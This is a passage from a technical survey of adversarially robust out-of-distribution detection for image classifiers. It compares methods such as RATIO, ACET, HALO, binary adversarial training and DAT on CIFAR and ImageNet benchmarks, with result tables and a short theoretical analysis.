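Part of the difficulty exists without any attack, since RATIO-0.25 separated unaltered CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of only 73.2. CIFAR-100 also has just 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. If a classifier often has low confidence on ID images, there is less room for OOD images to score lower.

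Images with more pixels do not necessarily have the same problem. Restricted ImageNet groups a subset of ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs and frogs, and its images have 224 × 224 pixels. Augustin and colleagues used an outlier radius of 7 for these images. An opponent who spread that change evenly could shift every value by about 0.018, the same as with a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR. These are the averages over the five OOD datasets in their detailed results.

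| Training | Clean AUROC | Worst-case AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 0.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.9 | 1.8 |
| ID-only adversarial, radius 3.5 | 83.8 | 38.9 |
| ACET | 98.2 | 91.5 |
| RATIO-1.75 | 98.1 | 94.1 |

RATIO does better here than on CIFAR-10, but the test may be easier. The training outliers were ImageNet's remaining classes, which include cars, aircraft and food. Three of the five OOD test sets cover these same subjects, though their images come from other collections.

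### What the robustness costs

RATIO-0.25 classified 93.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 96.2% for the ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 74.4% and 81.5%. These losses come mostly from perturbing the ID images. ID-only adversarial training at a radius of 0.5 lost more accuracy, reaching 90.8% on CIFAR-10 and 70.6% on CIFAR-100.

RATIO can also be worse than outlier exposure at detecting unaltered images. The gap in clean AUROC was 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 but 5 points on CIFAR-100, where RATIO-0.25 scored 86.9 and outlier exposure 91.9. RATIO was not worse on house numbers. A user who does not expect attacks therefore has little reason to choose RATIO over outlier exposure for CIFAR-100.

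Training on outliers also makes a classifier too unsure about ID images. Half of each RATIO batch consists of images on which the classifier is trained to be undecided, and this somewhat lowers its confidence on the other half too. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between RATIO-0.25's confidence and its accuracy was 26 percentage points, compared with 5 for the ordinary classifier. Dividing all the raw outputs by a suitable constant mostly corrects this. Augustin and colleagues did this for every model, and it reduced RATIO-0.25's gap on test images to 2.7 points without changing any predicted class.

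ACET loses less accuracy but is hard to train. On CIFAR-10, the larger network repeatedly ended up with an average confidence of about 10% on genuine CIFAR-10 images. A classifier that is undecided about every image satisfies the outlier term perfectly but is useless. Augustin and colleagues had to use a smaller network, and on CIFAR-100 neither size worked. Similarly, when Meinke and colleagues attacked another group's ACET models, the CIFAR-10 model was robust but the CIFAR-100 model was not. RATIO trained without such problems, perhaps because the added search around ID images stabilised it, but Augustin and colleagues did not test why.

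### Does perturbing outliers also help with ID images?

Augustin and colleagues argue that perturbing ID images and perturbing outliers in training support each other. Training on perturbed outliers makes a classifier's confidence less sensitive to small, meaningless details, and this may carry over to ID images. Both loss terms also encourage constant outputs across a small neighbourhood, so the outliers act as extra training data for stability, which should reduce overfitting.

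Their best evidence is ACET's accuracy under attack, which was 52.3% on CIFAR-10 even though ACET's training never perturbed an in-distribution image. But it was only 28.8% on house numbers and 6.2% on Restricted ImageNet. The search around outliers was weaker on Restricted ImageNet, with ten steps per image, which may have contributed to the low accuracy there.

RATIO-0.5 also beat ID-only adversarial training at the same radius, by 73.3% to 70.4% on CIFAR-10 and by 45.6% to 43.2% on CIFAR-100. The ID-only model lost robustness late in training, a sign of overfitting, whereas RATIO was at its best at the end. Augustin and colleagues used the version of the ID-only model that did best on test images under a short attack, so its late decline did not give RATIO an unfair advantage.

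Chen and colleagues' three methods provide an independent check. The table lists their classifiers' accuracy on ID images under an attack of 1/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed ID images only | 84.8 | 54.6 | 97.1 |
| Perturbed ID images, clean outliers | 78.6 | 53.0 | 94.1 |
| ALOE: both perturbed | 84.0 | 56.0 | 94.6 |

Adding clean outliers made the classifiers less robust, and perturbing those outliers recovered some or all of the loss. The perturbation therefore matters, as Augustin and colleagues claim. However, ALOE beat ID-only training on only one of the three datasets. A benefit for ID images is plausible but varies with the setting, and the argument for perturbing outliers depends on the detection results.

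### Choosing harder outliers

RATIO and ALOE pick their outliers at random, whereas ATOM selects hard ones near the boundary and perturbs some of them to move them closer to it. ATOM gives the classifier an extra class for outliers, so a CIFAR-10 model has eleven outputs, and the detector flags images based on the probability of the eleventh. It does not perturb ID images during training.

Training on hard outliers uses limited training time well, but it doesn't guarantee robustness. Meinke and colleagues' stronger attack reduced one ATOM model to an AUROC of 14.4 on CIFAR-100 images at a radius of 0.01. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, trained another ATOM model with different outliers and measured 49.8 on the same pair of datasets at a radius of 8/255. The higher figure at a radius three times as large could reflect a better model, but it comes from a single type of attack.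 When *HALO* altered the ID images instead, the AUROC fell to 3.3, which is unsurprising because ATOM never perturbs ID images in training.

### A test at a larger radius

Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared several methods that they trained on CIFAR-10 with the same network size. Both the training and the 40-step test attack used an l∞ radius of 8/255. One of the methods was TRADES, a form of ID-only adversarial training that separates accuracy from stability. Its loss for an ID image is

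−log p_y(x) + β · max of KL( p(x) ‖ p(z) ) over z within ε of x

The first term trains the classifier to label the unaltered image correctly. The second trains it to keep its class probabilities nearly the same when someone alters the image, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The table gives averages over six OOD datasets.

| Training | Unaltered | OOD altered | ID altered | Both altered |
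|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 96.7 | 64.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| TRADES, ID only | 72.0 | 60.5 | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| ALOE | 76.5 | 59.0 | 53.1 | 35.9 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 79.6 | 77.8 | 61.8 |

When only OOD images were altered, TRADES did slightly better than ALOE, although TRADES was trained without outliers. It led on every dataset except handwritten digits, five of the six. This is the strongest evidence against the view that training on perturbed outliers always helps, and it contradicts Chen and colleagues' results at 1/255, where ALOE beat ID-only training by a wide margin.

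Even without an attack, ALOE reached an AUROC of only 76.5, compared with 96.6 for outlier exposure with the same outlier data. This suggests that ALOE failed because it had learned little from its outliers. At a radius eight times as large as in Chen and colleagues' main tests, the worst-case perturbed versions of ID images and of outliers may be hard to separate. ALOE's loss is computed only on those perturbed versions, so separating the original images does not in itself reduce it.

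HALO (helper-based adversarial OOD detection) avoids this by extending TRADES to outliers. Its loss for an outlier x′ is

KL( p(x′) ‖ uniform ) + β · max of KL( p(x′) ‖ p(z) ) over z within ε of x′

"Uniform" means equal probability for every class. The first term trains the classifier to give the original outlier a uniform prediction, and the second keeps that prediction stable for nearby inputs. These are the two requirements in the dog and house-number example, and HALO can learn the first even where the second is hard to satisfy.

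For ID images, HALO adds a third term to the TRADES loss. This term doubles the perturbation that the search found and trains the model to give the resulting image the label that an ordinary classifier gives the image with the undoubled perturbation. This discourages the model from being stable far beyond the required radius, which would reduce accuracy.

HALO scored about 20 points higher than ALOE when only OOD images were altered, but the comparison does not show which difference between the methods is responsible. One difference is that HALO gives outliers twice the weight of ID images, whereas Chen and colleagues gave them half the weight. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that a higher outlier weight raised HALO's AUROC in every setting but slightly lowered accuracy. The balance between the stability terms mattered less, since weighting stability around outliers more heavily than around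 ID images raised the AUROC on altered OOD images only from 80.1 to 80.7.

When CIFAR-100 was the ID dataset and the attack altered both ID and OOD images, no method that Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested, including HALO, reached an AUROC of 50.

### The same question in two dimensions

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also built a small example in which every point can be drawn on a plane. Each of two ID classes fills a square with sides of 3 units, and outliers fill two more squares, to the upper left and lower right. An opponent can move any point by up to 1.5 units in each direction. The researchers trained a small network in four ways:

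- With ordinary outlier exposure, the network separated all the original points, but an opponent could push some across the boundary from either side.
- With an added stability term for ID points, it classified the whole neighbourhood of each ID square correctly but accepted some altered outliers.
- With the stability term on outliers instead, it rejected all altered outliers but was vulnerable to attacks on ID points.
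- With both terms, it made no mistakes on any allowed change.

The distances explain the pattern. The gap between the upper-left outliers and the upper ID class is 4 units wide at its narrowest, and ordinary training can put the boundary anywhere in it. If an opponent can move both ID points and outliers by 1.5 units, the boundary is safe only in the middle 1 unit. Training for stability around ID points pushes the boundary away from them and possibly too close to the outliers, while training for stability around outliers does the opposite.

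All four schemes use outliers, so the one with stability around ID points corresponds to Chen and colleagues' combination of perturbed ID images and clean outliers, and it fails in the same way. The scheme with stability only around outliers corresponds to ACET and is enough if the opponent cannot alter ID points. The test outliers come from the same squares as the training outliers, which makes the example easier than real detection in one important respect. A detector for photographs must also reject kinds of images missing from its outlier data.

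### Perturbing outliers with a single step

Most of the extra computation in ACET and RATIO goes into searching around outliers. A method from 2025, adversarial outlier exposure, replaces the search with a single step. Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, move each outlier in the direction that raises its energy score,

x̂ = x′ + ε · sign(∇ energy score(x′))

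and then apply the usual outlier exposure loss to x̂. Their outliers were about 10,000 artificial images from a generator trained only on ID data, so the method needs no collection like Tiny Images. They used it to train existing classifiers for ten more passes through the data.

On unaltered images, the method raised the average AUROC with the energy score from 93.8 for ordinary outlier exposure to 96.8 on CIFAR-10, and from 84.4 to 93.7 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell by less than one point compared with ordinary training. However, most of the AUROC gain does not depend on the direction of the step, since adding random noise to the outliers instead gave 96.6 and 91.1.

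Its worst-case robustness is unknown, because Botschen and colleagues tested it only against an attack that also takes a single step. Under this attack, a classifier with ordinary outlier exposure stayed above chance on every OOD dataset until the change to each value exceeded 0.75. Chen and colleagues' ten-step attack brought outlier exposure down to 25.1 on CIFAR-10 with changes of one brightness level. The networks and outliers differed, but a gap this large suggests that the single-step attack misses most of the changes that would fool a detector, so staying above chance against it is weak evidence of robustness.

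Botschen and colleagues also report that perturbing ID images made performance much worse, and that training with PGD consistently did worse than training with a single step. Both findings seem to conflict with RATIO, but their main measure was detection of unaltered images, which stronger adversarial training often makes worse. They did not test whether PGD training would have done better than single-step training against a PGD attack, which is the reason for training with PGD.

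## Does an adversarially trained detector learn the density of the data?

Binary adversarial training uses no class labels and trains a single discriminator to tell ID images from perturbed outliers. *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2022) points out that this closely resembles the training of an energy-based model such as JEM, since both methods search for images that the model wrongly scores highly and then lower their scores. Despite this resemblance, the paper's analysis shows that the discriminator's output is not a density. In the idealised case, the discriminator learns which images the ID distribution can produce, but not how probable each one is. In practice, what it learns depends on how far the training attack is allowed to move the outliers.

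### The objective and the algorithm

The discriminator has one output, f(x), which the sigmoid function σ turns into a number between 0 and 1:

D(x) = σ(f(x)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(x)))

The output f(x) serves as the detection score, and −f(x) as the energy. Training maximises

average over ID images of [ log D(x) ] + average over outliers of [ min of log(1 − D(z)) over z within ε of x′ ]

Suppose D is 0.9 for a photograph of a truck, which contributes log 0.9, or −0.11. An unaltered house number with a D of 0.1 would contribute log(1 − 0.1), which is also −0.11. But if PGD finds a near-copy of the house number with a D of 0.8, that copy contributes log(1 − 0.8), or −1.61, and training concentrates on lowering its score.

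Earlier researchers had used this objective to detect attacks. They trained one discriminator per class to separate images of that class from perturbed images of the other classes. Yin, Li and Rohde instead used a single discriminator and broad outlier data, and they also had an algorithm for generating images.

1. Take a batch of ID images and an equal number of outliers. For CIFAR-10, the outliers come from Tiny Images.
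2. Move each outlier K steps uphill in f. Each step has a fixed length λ: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + λ · ∇f(xₜ) / ‖∇f(xₜ)‖.
3. Adjust the network once, to raise D on the ID images and lower it on the moved outliers.
4. Repeat, increasing K in stages from 0 to 25.

The search uses no projection, so with a step length of 0.1 an outlier can end up an l2 distance of 2.5 from its starting point. After training, the same search turns an unrelated photograph into something that looks like an in-distribution image.

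Yin, Li and Rohde trained a separate detector for CIFAR-10. They limited the search around outliers to a radius of 0.5 and also perturbed the in-distribution images, within a radius of 0.25. They describe the method as a binary variant of RATIO, and its worst-case AUROC was close to RATIO's.

### Without an attack, the target is a ratio

If ε is zero, the objective describes an ordinary discriminator. An image x then contributes p_in(x) · log D(x) + p_out(x) · log(1 − D(x)), where p_in and p_out are its densities under the ID data and the outlier data. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives the best value:

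D(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

This is the probability that x is ID if it came from an equal mixture of the two sources. The corresponding f(x) is log p_in(x) − log p_out(x), the log of the density ratio.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that several detectors trained on outliers estimate combinations of the same few quantities, chiefly this probability. A classifier with an extra class for outliers, such as ATOM's, estimates it directly as one minus the probability of the extra class. Outlier exposure mixes it with the class probabilities. If P is the probability that x is ID, the best possible classifier under that loss gives class k the probability

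P · p(k | x, ID) + (1 − P) / K

With ten classes, an image that is ID with a probability of 0.95 but could equally be a cat or a dog has a highest class probability of 0.95 · 0.5 + 0.005, or 0.48. An image that has only an even chance of being ID, but would clearly be a truck if it were, gets about 0.5 · 0.95 + 0.05, or 0.525. The confidence score ranks the second image higher, although it is less likely to be ID. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues found that this difference mattered little in practice, since the methods detected unaltered OOD images about equally well when trained in the same way.

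A small example shows how a ratio differs from a density. Suppose there are only four pictures, with the following probabilities.

| Picture | ID probability | Outlier probability | D without an attack | D with an unlimited attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common truck | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Rare truck | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| Empty sky | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| House number | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | At most 0.5 |

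A density model scores an image of empty sky above an image of a rare truck because empty sky is more common in the ID data. The ratio of ID density to outlier density reverses this order because empty sky is even more common among the outliers. Dividing by the density of a background model corrects the scores of simple images in the same way.

The ratio also doesn't depend on how images are encoded. For example, squaring every pixel value is reversible, but it stretches some parts of the space of images and compresses others, so it can change which of two images has the higher density. The ratio stays the same because squaring changes p_in and p_out by the same factor at each image.

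The disadvantage is that the ratio depends on the outlier data. Adding more photographs of skies to the outlier data would lower the score of sky images, even if the ID data stayed the same. For a kind of image that appears in neither source, the ratio is zero divided by zero, and the training objective doesn't determine the network's output.

### With an unlimited attack, the target is the support

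If the opponent may instead move an outlier any distance, the outliers' starting points no longer matter, so the best discriminator no longer depends on the ratio. Proposition 1 in Yin, Li and Rohde's paper describes this discriminator, assuming the search always finds the highest score. The discriminator outputs exactly 1/2 on the support of the ID distribution, which is the set of images the distribution can produce, and at most 1/2 everywhere else.

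The proof is short.

1. Fix a discriminator and let α be its highest value on any image. The opponent moves every outlier to a point where D equals α, so the outlier term is log(1 − α).
2. Since D never exceeds α, the ID term is at most log α. It reaches this value only if D equals α on the whole support.
3. The objective is therefore at most log α + log(1 − α). This is −2.41 for α = 0.9 and −1.39 for α = 0.5, where it is highest.
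4. To reach that maximum, −log 4, the discriminator must output 1/2 on the whole support and nothing higher anywhere else.

A rare truck and a common truck thus get the same score, so the discriminator has discarded the information that makes up a density.

The "at most" in the proposition rules out OOD images that score higher than ID images but does not guarantee that any OOD image scores lower. A discriminator that outputs 1/2 for every image satisfies the proposition, although it would be useless as a detector. No theorem about unlimited attacks could usefully guarantee worst-case detection, because an unlimited attacker can turn an image of a house number into a real photograph of a truck.

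Limiting the radius changes the optimum. If no perturbation within the radius can turn an outlier into an ID image, the discriminator can output nearly 1 on every ID image and nearly 0 throughout the neighbourhood of every outlier, as a detector should. Yin, Li and Rohde used an outlier radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, which is closer to this setting than to that of Proposition 1.

The other assumptions also fail in practice. PGD finds a local maximum, which may not be the global one. The proof allows D to be any function, but a network can represent only some functions. The proof also treats the ID distribution as known, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a flexible enough network could give high scores to those images alone. To reduce this overfitting, Yin, Li and Rohde randomly cropped, flipped and perturbed the ID images during training.

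Generative adversarial networks (GANs) use the same objective as binary adversarial training but optimize it in the reverse order. A GAN trains a generator to produce images that a discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator is chosen first, and the discriminator is then optimized against it. At the solution, the generated images match the data, so the discriminator outputs 1/2 on them. Its output on all other images is undefined because the objective does not depend on it. In binary adversarial training, the discriminator is chosen first and the attack then searches for images that it scores highly, so a high score anywhere the search can reach increases the discriminator's loss. Yin, Li and Rohde argue that this makes their discriminator better suited to OOD detection than a GAN's.

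### Why the outliers must be diverse

An untrained network's score has many local peaks far from any ID image. In each round of training, the outliers climb to some of these peaks, and the update then lowers those peaks. A peak that no outlier reaches stays in place.

Yin, Li and Rohde showed this in two dimensions, with ID points drawn from a Gaussian in the middle of a square. When the outliers started from all over the square, training removed the peaks that D had away from the ID points. After training, D was about 1/2 on the ID points and slightly lower elsewhere, and its gradient pointed towards the ID points from all sides. When every outlier started in the lower left corner, D still had peaks in other parts of the square after training.

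The differences in D were tiny. In the run with outliers from all over the square, the colour scale of the final plot covers only values from about 0.497 to 0.498. These differences can still rank unaltered points correctly, but they leave little margin against an attacker who can move a point to where D is higher.

The diversity of the outlier set also mattered for images, although the test measured how well the CIFAR-10 model generated images, not how well it detected outliers. Yin, Li and Rohde compared three outlier sets: one class of CIFAR-100, all of CIFAR-100, and Tiny Images. Tiny Images, the most diverse, gave the lowest (best) Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones.

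A remaining peak matters if an opponent can reach it from an OOD image within the allowed radius. The training outliers therefore have to cover the kinds of images an opponent might start from. A peak that can only be reached from random noise would be harmless in a test where the OOD images are house numbers.

### The gradient compared with maximum likelihood

Maximum-likelihood training of an energy-based model, the method behind JEM, changes the network's parameters in the direction

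average over ID images of [ ∇f(x) ] − average over samples from the model of [ ∇f(x) ]

where ∇ is now the gradient with respect to the parameters. The first part raises the scores of ID images and the second lowers those of the samples. For binary adversarial training, the direction is

average over ID images of [ (1 − σ(f(x))) · ∇f(x) ] − average over moved outliers of [ σ(f(x)) · ∇f(x) ]

The two expressions differ in the source of the second set of images and in the scaling factors, 1 − σ(f) and σ(f), which depend on the current score.

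| Score f | Factor for an ID image | Factor for a moved outlier |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Once an ID image scores 3, training almost stops raising its score. An outlier that scores 3 after the adversarial search still has its gradient multiplied by 0.95, so training pushes its score down hard. Maximum likelihood, by contrast, pushes up the score of an ID image just as hard at 3,000 as at 3, and only better samples can balance that push.

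To test whether the scaling factors explain their method's stability, Yin, Li and Rohde switched to the maximum-likelihood update but kept PGD and the rest of the algorithm. Even at a learning rate of one millionth, the gap between the average scores of ID images and moved outliers grew quickly until the numbers overflowed. This is good evidence that the scaling factors matter, but they may not be the only reason JEM is less stable, since JEM also uses a different search.

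The same factors explain why the method learns the support. Suppose the moved outliers have come to match the ID data exactly. Under maximum likelihood, the two averages are then equal and cancel out whatever the scores are, so training can stop with f equal to the log-density plus a constant. Under binary adversarial training, what remains is

average over ID images of [ (1 − 2σ(f(x))) · ∇f(x) ]

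In a flexible network, this disappears only when σ(f) = 1/2, and so f = 0, on every ID image. If f were still higher for common trucks than for rare ones, training would continue until the difference was gone.

### PGD compared with Langevin sampling

JEM's Langevin sampling adds noise at every step, so if run long enough, it would visit images in proportion to their probability under the model. This is why maximum likelihood can recover a density. PGD adds no noise, so it climbs to the nearest peak and stays there. It can reach different peaks only from different starting points, which is another reason the outliers must be varied.

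PGD also takes steps of a fixed length. With a step length of 0.1, it moves an image by 0.1 whether the gradient has a norm of 0.5 or 50. A Langevin step that multiplies the gradient by 0.1 would instead move the image by 0.05 or 5, apart from the noise. Gradients can change a lot during training, so Langevin samples may suddenly move much further than before, which Yin, Li and Rohde suggest is another source of instability.

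In theory, then, Langevin training learns a density and binary adversarial training does not, but the practical difference is smaller. JEM takes only 20 sampling steps per update, and models trained with such short runs typically don't settle into a distribution that matches the data if sampling continues. Binary adversarial training has the same problem, and the generated images became saturated when Yin, Li and Rohde ran the search for too many steps.

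The discriminator can also separate ID images from outliers too easily. On large photographs of faces, it did so perfectly after a few hundred updates, but the outliers had moved only a small part of the permitted distance and looked nothing like faces. Yin, Li and Rohde think the network had found a few low-level features that distinguished the two sets but gave the search no useful direction, much as gradient masking does. A penalty on the squared gradient of the score at ID images, known as R1 regularisation, solved the problem.

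### Dual Adversarial Training

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, added class labels to this approach. The final version appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations as *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*. Their method, DAT, uses a classifier's energy score g(x), the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its outputs, as the discriminator's output. The training loss has three terms:

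average over ID images of [ max of −log p_y(z) over z within ε of x ] + average over ID images of [ −log σ(g(x)) ] + average over moved outliers of [ −log(1 − σ(g(x̂))) ]

The first term is ordinary adversarial training on ID images, and the other two are binary adversarial training. To move an outlier, the program picks a class at random and raises that class's output for up to 40 or 50 steps on CIFAR-10, with no limit on the total distance the outlier moves. Raising g directly often made training diverge.

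RATIO's outlier term penalises differences between the class outputs, whereas DAT's penalises their overall level. Suppose a ten-class network outputs 5 for every class on an outlier. RATIO's term is then at its minimum of 2.3, while DAT's is 7.3, far above its minimum of zero. If the outputs are instead −5 for "truck" and −20 for every other class, DAT's term is only 0.007, but RATIO's is 13.5 because the network is more than 99.99% confident in "truck". Training with DAT can therefore leave a classifier extremely confident about an OOD image.

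In the ideal case, each class output on the support equals the logarithm of that class's probability. An image that is clearly a truck has a truck output of 0 and very low outputs for the other classes. An image equally likely to be a cat or a dog has an output of about −0.69 for each of those two classes. In both cases, g is 0. The final version of the paper acknowledges that the model therefore cannot tell common ID images from rare ones. Off the support, g is at most 0, which leaves the same gap as Proposition 1.

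Yin, Zhang and colleagues train in two stages to avoid a problem caused by batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using the statistics of the current batch. The moved outliers change throughout training, so these statistics drift, and so does the score of a given image.

1. Train the classifier on perturbed ID images only, with batch normalisation switched on. An existing robust classifier can be used instead.
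2. Freeze the normalisation statistics and continue training with all three terms.

For CIFAR-10, the first stage takes 300 passes through the data and the second takes 26. The researchers estimate that the whole procedure takes about 1.4 times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

DAT does not need the separate R1 penalty because adversarial training on ID images already limits how steeply the outputs can change there, which limits the gradient that R1 would penalise. In a run on ImageNet, the gradients stayed bounded with adversarial training on the classification term and grew by orders of magnitude without it.

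Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) interpret ordinary adversarial training, which uses no outliers, as a biased form of maximum-likelihood training in which perturbed ID images take the place of model samples (*A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability of Adversarial Training*). This may be why robust classifiers can generate recognisable images, though not very good ones.

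### Robustness and image quality

The table gives results from the final version. Accuracy under attack is measured at an l2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR and 3.0 on ImageNet. The DAT models used at most 40 search steps on CIFAR-10, 45 on CIFAR-100 and 15 on ImageNet.

| ID dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | JEM | 92.9 | 40.5 | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ID-only adversarial | 92.4 | 75.7 | 28.4 |
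| CIFAR-10 | RATIO | 92.2 | 76.3 | 22.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | DAT | 91.9 | 75.8 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ID-only adversarial | 72.2 | 47.8 | 23.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | RATIO | 71.6 | 47.7 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | DAT | 65.8 | 45.9 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ID-only adversarial | 64.9 | 40.0 | 15.1 |
| ImageNet | DAT | 61.3 | 40.0 | 6.9 |

DAT generates much better images than the other robust models and loses almost no robust accuracy, but on CIFAR-100 its ordinary accuracy is about six points lower. More search steps improve the images but reduce accuracy. A larger ImageNet model reached an FID of 3.29, about the same as a specialised image generator from 2024 (3.30). Earlier JEM-type models had not worked on images of this size.

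Good generated images do not show that the model has learned a density. The program that generates them starts from varied photographs, chooses the class itself and stops after a number of steps that the researchers tuned for the best FID. Much of the variety in the images may come from the starting photographs rather than the energy function.

The amount of outlier data made little difference to image quality. On ImageNet, the 2025 preprint reports an FID of 6.9 with 1,000 outliers and 6.6 with 300,000. Random cropping made the small set more varied, and without it the FID was 8.0. The final version of the paper also reports that DAT can start its search from pure noise and still match the accuracy of standard DAT, with and without an attack. These findings concern classification and image quality, so they don't contradict the need for diverse outliers in detection.

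### Does DAT detect OOD images?

The final version reports that DAT generally does worse than RATIO at OOD detection. The preprint gives detailed figures for 1,024 images per OOD dataset, attacked with PGD within an l2 radius of 1.0. The table shows the AUROC for CIFAR-10 models before and after the attack.

| Training and score | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID-only adversarial, confidence | 87.6 → 63.6 | 96.3 → 83.1 | 85.0 → 79.0 |
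| RATIO, confidence | 91.6 → 75.2 | 98.4 → 91.3 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| DAT, confidence | 87.1 → 64.8 | 96.1 → 83.3 | 89.2 → 82.6 |
| DAT, energy score | 84.8 → 66.5 | 80.1 → 60.5 | 100.0 → 99.8 |

DAT is hardly better than the ID-only classifier on photographs with the confidence score, although it was also trained on outliers. It does far worse on house numbers with the energy score, which the outlier term trains directly. Yin, Zhang and colleagues also trained a version with RATIO's stronger image augmentation, but this did not close the gap with RATIO. They attribute the gap to the objectives, since RATIO's outlier term directly targets detection and theirs targets image generation.

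The length of the search probably contributes. A DAT outlier can move up to 4.0 in l2 distance before the loss is computed, so training mostly lowers scores at the end of that path, near the ID data. An attack with a radius of 1.0 stays close to the original house number, where the loss has little direct effect late in training. RATIO searches exactly that neighbourhood. The researchers also chose which version of each model to keep by its FID, and the version with the best FID is not necessarily the best detector. Search length may not be the full explanation, since Yin, Li and Rohde's models of faces, cats and churches were also trained with long searches and still detected perturbed outliers well, perhaps because each model covers a single, narrow subject.

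The order is different on CIFAR-100, where DAT's AUROC under attack was 51.5 against CIFAR-10 images and 58.2 against house numbers, compared with 38.0 and 43.6 for RATIO. This lead is hard to trust because the RATIO model in this comparison may have been a poor one. It also did worse than the ID-only classifier on both datasets, whereas RATIO was far ahead on average in Augustin and colleagues' tests. DAT failed on uniform noise, with an AUROC of 40.2 even before the attack.

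On ImageNet, at a radius of 3.0, DAT did worse than the ID-only classifier on all three OOD datasets. On house numbers, DAT scored 77.5 and the classifier scored 80.9. Yin, Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding RATIO's outlier term to DAT's loss might combine good image generation with robust detection, but they did not test this.

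## How do robust detectors compare with likelihood and confidence baselines?

Detectors trained on perturbed outliers do far better under attack than outlier exposure or JEM. Yin, Li and Rohde provide the most direct comparison, testing their binary discriminator for CIFAR-10 against three earlier methods, outlier exposure, JEM and RATIO. They took the figures for the earlier methods from Augustin and colleagues and tested their own detector with the same settings, including an l2 radius of 1.0. The table gives the AUROC on unaltered OOD images, then under attack.

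| OOD images | Outlier exposure | JEM | RATIO | Binary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 99.4 → 0.6 | 89.3 → 7.3 | 96.5 → 81.3 | 93.0 → 81.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.4 → 2.7 | 87.6 → 19.2 | 91.6 → 73.0 | 88.3 → 70.3 |
| ImageNet | 89.8 → 1.5 | 86.7 → 21.2 | 91.3 → 73.5 | 89.7 → 71.2 |
| Uniform noise | 99.5 → 43.1 | 11.8 → 2.5 | 99.9 → 99.8 | 100 → 100 |

A detector's performance on unaltered inputs is a poor predictor of its worst-case performance. Outlier exposure is the best of the four detectors on unaltered house numbers, but it gives an altered house number a higher score than a genuine CIFAR-10 photograph in more than 99% of pairs. The binary discriminator performs 6.4 points worse than outlier exposure on unaltered house numbers and 81 points better on altered ones.

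Even the robust detectors make many mistakes. With an AUROC of 73.0, RATIO ranks an altered CIFAR-100 image above a genuine CIFAR-10 photograph in about 27% of pairs. A stronger attack could lower the robust detectors' AUROCs further, whereas those of outlier exposure and JEM on photographs are already too low to fall much more.

For each set of photographs, the RATIO column gives the better result of two models, RATIO-0.25 and RATIO-0.5, which Augustin and colleagues' appendix lists separately. The choice hardly matters, because the two models differ by at most 1.1 points under attack on these sets.

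Yin, Li and Rohde left out two of the original six OOD datasets. JEM also did badly on those, with its score falling under attack from 91.6 to 20.6 on classrooms and from 83.1 to 16.5 on smoothed noise. Over all six, it averaged 75.0 on unaltered images and 14.6 under attack. Without uniform noise, those averages rise to 87.7 and 17.0, while the worst-case average is 1.8 for outlier exposure and 0 for an ordinary classifier. JEM's training therefore seems to provide some robustness, but far too little to be useful.

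### Real outliers and a search around them

The four methods differ in whether they train on real outliers and whether they search for inputs that the model wrongly scores highly.

| Method | Outlier photographs | Search during training | Where the search starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | Yes | No | – |
| JEM | No | Yes | Noise |
| RATIO | Yes | Yes | Outlier photographs |
| Binary adversarial training | Yes | Yes | Outlier photographs |

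During training, JEM's search may never pass near a photograph of a house number. RATIO and the binary discriminator are trained with searches around photographs, and the test attack also starts from photographs in three of the four rows. Yin, Li and Rohde attribute the difference in results to training on real and diverse outliers.

The results fit this explanation, but the methods differ in too many other ways for the table to prove it. ACET, which adds a search to outlier exposure, provides better evidence that the search matters. Its AUROC under attack is 76.1 on house numbers, 69.9 on CIFAR-100 and 72.8 on ImageNet, not far below RATIO's figures.

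The importance of the starting point is less certain. Researchers could test it by changing only the starting point. They could train a JEM whose chains start from outlier photographs, or a RATIO model that uses only noise as outliers, and then attack the model around photographs of house numbers.

### Which score did the attack raise?

JEM can score an image by its density or by its highest class probability. Augustin and colleagues used the highest class probability for every model, and their attack searched for the image that maximised it. JEM's AUROCs without the attack confirm which score they used, because on house numbers and CIFAR-100 they match those that Grathwohl and colleagues report for JEM's class probability. For JEM's density, Grathwohl and colleagues report an AUROC of 67 on both datasets.

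The table therefore contains no attack on a likelihood score. JEM's fall to 7.3 shows that an opponent can easily raise the confidence of a classifier trained as an energy-based model, but it doesn't show how easily the density could be raised.

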